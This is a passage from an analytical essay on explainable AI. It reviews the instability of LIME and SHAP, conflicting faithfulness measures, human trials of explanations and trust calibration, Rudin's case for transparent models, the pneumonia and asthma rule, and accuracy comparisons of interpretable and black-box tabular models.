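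Later studies support the complaint about arbitrary settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a model receives age in bands instead of as an exact number. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP both sample at random, so their scores vary between runs on the same input. The study measured this noise first, then found that switching to age bands moved SHAP's score for age by more than the noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in two. The switch altered between 0.8 and 5.8 per cent of the predicted classes, yet most people's SHAP explanations changed materially. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that the choice of model matters too. Models of different types can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP explanations, so two banks could refuse the same applicant and truthfully give different reasons.

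Different methods also disagree about the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing how they treat missing features. That would help with the loan applicant, where LIME and SHAP used the same eight people but weighted them differently.

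Measures are no longer scarce, but they conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight of them and proves that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the tester removes the features that the explanation names. Sufficiency measures how well the model keeps its score when the tester keeps only those features. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused them because they work as a clerk. This explanation passes the comprehensiveness test, because the model would have approved the same person in another job. It fails the sufficiency test, because the model approves a 40-year-old clerk with an income of 1,500. An explanation that names low income instead passes both tests.

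Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness has no single correct measure, because a list of important features does not specify what is being claimed about the model. That has to be settled by how the explanation will be used. Their example is American credit law, which requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. The law provides some grounds for judging this procedure, since the stated reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the notices are meant both to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short. But these requirements do not settle every choice in the calculation. Choosing a measure to fit the use seems a better answer to the students than another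 benchmark, though someone has to argue for a measure in each new setting.

Text has received more attention since 2021 and has the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to a set of common-sense questions. On average across four models, the two tests gave opposite results 48 per cent of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

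### Testing explanations on people

For evaluation more broadly, Giannotti and colleagues borrow three categories from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

- Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal definition as a proxy for interpretability and needs no human subjects.
- Application-grounded evaluation has experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors test a diagnostic assistant.
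- Human-grounded evaluation has lay people try simplified tasks, to find out whether an explanation is understandable in general.

Formal proxies take little effort to use, but they cannot show that an explanation helps anyone make better decisions. Although lay people are easier to recruit than experts, they may use an explanation differently from a loan officer who has seen thousands of applications.

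The chapter also says the goal of an explanation is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Its authors object to treating trust as a "single-direction road", because trust sometimes needs to fall. This conflicts with their earlier aim of building trust, unless an explanation makes people trust good decisions more and bad ones less. A questionnaire that finds higher trust cannot establish this, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating higher trust as a success. A trial needs to record how often people accept correct advice and, separately, how often they reject wrong advice.

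Answering questions at Southampton on 20 October 2021, Giannotti said that researchers already had well-formulated methods for scoring explanations and their agreement with the black box, but that judging the quality of the overall decision was much harder. When asked about policymakers' trust in AI, she said that developers should run trials with and without explanations before deploying a system, with help from psychologists and sociologists. Later disputes over faithfulness suggest that she was too optimistic about the scores, but her call for trials was sound.

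Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people given AI advice alone. The 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a high risk of bias reported larger gains (0.28) than studies with a low risk (0.05). Without the high-risk studies, the average gain over advice alone fell to 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

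Haag also found no significant difference between feature importances, examples and counterfactuals. The Pisa group thinks some forms suit lay people better. They may still be right about readability, but these trials give little reason to expect one form to lead to more accurate decisions than another. The trials measured only accuracy, not trust calibration.

Other experiments have measured reliance directly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which people did 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. Performance improved, but much the same pattern would appear if people had simply become a little more compliant. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied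 on the AI more with explanations but were not meaningfully more accurate. Participants who saw only the AI's predictions already relied on them more when the predictions were correct.

Results from experts are no more encouraging. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), scheduling experts liked the explanations, but their acceptance of the advice and their confidence did not change significantly. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were meant to check. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed a study of dermatologists and found that explanations did not improve on plain AI advice. Combining independent judgments from the doctors and the AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

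One likely reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues from earlier experiments. People also get little chance to learn when to trust a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only if they were told the right answers. Those who weren't told found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. A bank teller similarly lacks feedback on refused loans, since nobody finds out whether those applicants would have repaid them.

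Some explanations do help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people and AI answered questions together, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. On this measure, all three explanations in a study of deceptive texts helped. In a study that asked people to judge whether texts were positive or negative, explanations added little because they contained hardly any useful information that people lacked. The paper recommends first running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people lack, then choosing the explanation that supplies it.

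## The argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong

Giannotti and colleagues introduce the transparent models in their tutorial with an argument against the methods they have just taught. It has four steps:

1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any other explanation misrepresents the black box for some inputs.
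3. An explanatory model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is therefore wrong 10 per cent of the time.
4. People who cannot know whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Transparent models are supposed to solve this problem, because people know from the start how such a model reaches its decisions.

Cynthia Rudin's earlier paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same argument in nearly the same words. The chapter does not cite it, although its reference list includes two other papers that Rudin co-wrote. The chapter's list of harms from opaque models also closely follows hers, but replaces people wrongly denied parole with people wrongly denied loans. Step 2 mistakenly reverses Rudin's meaning. She warns that an explanation can be an inaccurate representation of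 the model for some inputs, while the chapter warns of "the danger" that it "can accurately represent" the model for those inputs.

### Same decisions, different reasons

Step 1 wrongly assumes that two models with the same outputs are the same model. In the loan example, the bank refuses applicants with an income of 900 or less, unless they are under 25 and not clerks. Suppose someone explains this rule with a points table that gives 2 points for an income of 900 or less, 1 for being a clerk and −1 for being under 25, with a refusal at 2 points or more. The table gives the same decision as the bank for every possible applicant, but for partly different reasons. For example, a 40-year-old clerk gets a point for the job, although the bank's model doesn't use job at that age.

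Rudin makes the same point about models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so an explanatory model could use race instead and still make fairly accurate predictions. This explanation would falsely attribute a Black defendant's predicted arrest to their race. She thinks ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores was an explanation of this kind. She would call such models "summaries of predictions".

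The points table also shows that an explanation can match a black box perfectly. Rudin answers that the black box is then unnecessary, and she is right that the bank should use the table instead. That is a reason to replace some black boxes, but it does not show that every explanation is wrong.

Many explanations do not imitate the whole model. The counterfactual that the applicant would have got the loan with an income above 900 is exactly true, even though it leaves most of the model undescribed. Buijsman thinks counterfactuals and feature importances correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. Rudin objects that such explanations can leave out too much. She shows two almost identical saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute".

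### What 90 per cent agreement measures

Step 3 concerns the cases where the outputs differ. Those errors are easier to catch than a wrong reason for the right output, because anyone who can query the black box can run both models on a case and discard the explanation if the outputs don't match.

The cruder surrogate from the loan example, which uses only income, has a fidelity of 0.875. It matches the bank's decision on all three refusals, yet it would mislead two of those applicants. It implies that a different job would not have helped the 22-year-old clerk, when it would have secured the loan. It also implies that age made no difference to the 40-year-old non-clerk, although the bank would have approved the same person at 22. In principle, a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time could give the right reasons in all of the cases where they agree, or in none.

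### Trust without explanations

Step 4 goes from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, which makes sense only if trust in a model depends on explaining it. Buijsman discusses four papers that deny this. One is by Robbins, who, as mentioned earlier, claims that useful explanations would make machine learning redundant.

In another paper, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, because they could see that it did. Some treatments that doctors chose on theoretical grounds harmed patients. London concludes that people should judge algorithms by their results too. Buijsman replies that understanding a treatment is different from understanding a decision. Doctors may not know how lithium stabilises mood, but they can say why they chose it for a patient, and a diagnostic algorithm takes over part of that choice. He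 adds that the harmful treatments London cites show how dangerous it is to decide for bad reasons, which is an argument for finding out an algorithm's reasons.

Durán and Jongsma start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a doctor can trust a reliable algorithm without understanding it. They also argue that explanation tools cannot make a black box transparent, because someone would first have to show that the tool describes the black box correctly, then justify that demonstration, and so on without end. Rudin also doubts that people can verify such explanations, but she would replace the black box, while Durán and Jongsma would check how reliable it is. Buijsman sees no endless regress, because a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that alters the output. He concedes that the worry is fair for surrogate trees and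 linear approximations, the main target of Rudin's argument.

Krishnan, in the fourth paper, argues that other tools can do most of what people want from explanations. For example, reliability can justify belief in a model's outputs, and checks on outcomes and training data can reveal discrimination. Buijsman's best reply is that a good overall record does not show whether a model handled an unusual patient sensibly. If a doctor and an algorithm disagree after considering the same evidence, a list of that evidence will not show which of them reasoned better. But he accepts that explanation is only one tool among several, and says his replies do not amount to a positive case for requiring it.

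In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They argue that explanations do not contribute to this kind of trust between a doctor and an AI system, but may contribute to the public's trust in the doctor and the system together. Patients may have more confidence in a doctor who keeps checking the system.

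Step 4 therefore fails as a general rule. A poor explanation of a well-tested model is not evidence against the model. But good test results are not always enough, as an old project on pneumonia showed.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

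A less accurate model, made up of rules learned from the data, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked the doctors on the project about this rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. If hospitals had sent these patients home because a model classed them as low-risk, the patients would have lost the care that had kept them alive.

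The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data, rather than discovering this by explaining the network. They could have corrected the error, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the network would have sent them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that error by changing a single weight.

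Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana also lists heart disease, and he believes the old network had learned such patterns too. The rules from the 1990s had not revealed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so a team that relied on those rules and corrected only for asthma would have left other patients in danger.

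Giannotti and colleagues use the case to show why people need explanations, and write that the model "incorrectly concluded" that asthma patients were less likely to die. The conclusion was true of the data, but using it to decide which patients to admit would be dangerous. Caruana notes that an insurer could properly use it to forecast deaths. The case is better evidence for transparent models than for post-hoc explanations, because a transparent model exposed the problem.

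It also complicates London's advice to judge algorithms by results. Testing accuracy on past patients could not reveal the danger, because those with asthma had already received the extra care. A clinical trial might have revealed it, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk.

### Trees, rules and additive models

The first transparent models in the chapter are decision trees and rule sets. Trees are easy to follow but relatively inaccurate, and a small change in the data can produce a very different tree. Averaging many trees in a random forest helps with both problems but makes the model opaque. Individual rules are also easy to read, but a model with too many of them is hard to follow.

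Rudin blames part of the inaccuracy on older algorithms that add one condition at a time and never reconsider the whole. She prefers to search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, this approach produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS and uses far fewer inputs.

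A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and *f*₁ is the curve for feature *x*₁. The function *g* converts the outcome to a scale on which effects add up, such as the logarithm of the odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Anyone can plot the curve for age and read off what age contributes at 40 or 80. A GA2M also includes terms for pairs of features:

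*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each pair can be shown as a heat map. The 2015 pneumonia model was a GA2M with 46 single-feature terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

The Berlin students tried the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), Microsoft's version of this kind of model. It learns the curves by what *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) calls cyclic gradient boosting. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the current errors using only the first feature, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and moves on to the next feature. After many rounds, it adds up each feature's trees to get a stepped curve. To reduce overfitting, it repeats the process on random samples of the data and averages the results.

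Giannotti and colleagues write that a plain GAM is significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. The pneumonia data are an exception, with AUCs of 0.854 for the GAM, 0.858 for the GA2M and 0.846 for a random forest.

### The price in accuracy

In the chapter, Giannotti and colleagues disagree with Rudin about accuracy. They write that transparent models are usually less accurate and that the choice is mostly a trade-off. They prefer transparency in fields like health care, but ask why anyone would refuse an algorithm that saves lives by improving on the transparent model by 10 per cent.

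The pneumonia researchers faced a similar choice. They refused their network, though it was ahead by 0.09 on one dataset, because they could not tell from its lead on past patients how many future patients it would save. If a trial had shown that a black box saved more lives, the chapter's question would be much harder to answer. Even Rudin's proposed regulation would allow such a system, since it would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

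Rudin disputes how often this situation arises. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She also suspects that most datasets allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, often including a simple one.

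At Southampton, five days after the Berlin school ended, Giannotti sounded closer to Rudin. Someone asked whether a linear model that can explain a deep network should replace it. Giannotti answered that anyone who has a linear model "must stay with the linear model". She considered local explanations a good solution when nobody can build a good transparent substitute for the whole black box, which she thought was very difficult with many features. Her position is a better guide than the chapter's argument because it gives post-hoc methods a role without treating them as always right or always wrong.

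Recent benchmarks show how large the gap is for tabular data. The strongest models for such data are now tabular foundation models. These are transformers that train on many other tables, often synthetic ones, and then make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one of them, TabICLv2, with other methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

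| | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Best tree ensemble | 84.9 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

EBM is within a point of the best tree ensemble on three of the four collections, which supports Rudin. It is 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2, which supports the chapter, though only logistic regression is behind by around 10 points. EBM does worse when predicting numbers instead of classes, with an average error on 119 datasets 25 per cent higher than TabICLv2's.

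These tests used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, and the gap may be different with more data. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods the way chess players are rated. A tuned EBM scored 1292 and the tree ensemble LightGBM scored 1532. That difference means LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five, although the rating does not show by how much. The best black boxes have also improved since TabICLv2. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that scores 115 points higher on the same benchmark but ranks only 11th.

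Other researchers are more optimistic. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) as strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and colleagues' own study of 216 datasets cannot show whether the trade-off exists, because it compares 16 interpretable models only with one another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more specifically that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends mostly on interactions among many features.

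TICL³, Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, recovers much of the lost accuracy. It uses the foundation model TabICLv2 to find training cases similar to the new one, then fits a linear model whose coefficients determine the prediction. Only this last step is transparent. The coefficients account exactly for the linear score, but not for how TabICLv2 chose the similar cases, and a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced that choice.

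### Images and language

For images, Giannotti and colleagues consider concepts the most promising route to transparency, but think a fully transparent method is still far off. Their example is concept whitening, which Rudin helped develop. It changes how a network trains, whereas TCAV examines a finished network. Concept whitening removes the correlations between the directions in one layer and rotates them so that each chosen concept has its own direction. People can then see how strongly an image activates the "stripes" concept, but not how the earlier layers detected the stripes. As with TCAV, people have to choose the concepts, which is a lot of work when a task has a thousand classes.

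According to the chapter, no transparent design for text can reproduce a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers have since made parts of transformers readable. Backpack language models, which a Stanford group introduced in 2023, give each word several fixed vectors that people can inspect. The prediction depends on a weighted sum of these vectors, but an ordinary transformer sets the weights, so again only the last step is transparent.

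In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero. They could trace the computations behind some simple tasks, which goes further than making the last step readable. But making the models sparser made them less capable, and larger ones were hard to keep interpretable. Neither project produced a transparent equivalent of a large language model, so neither contradicts the chapter's statement, although parts of a transformer can be transparent by design.
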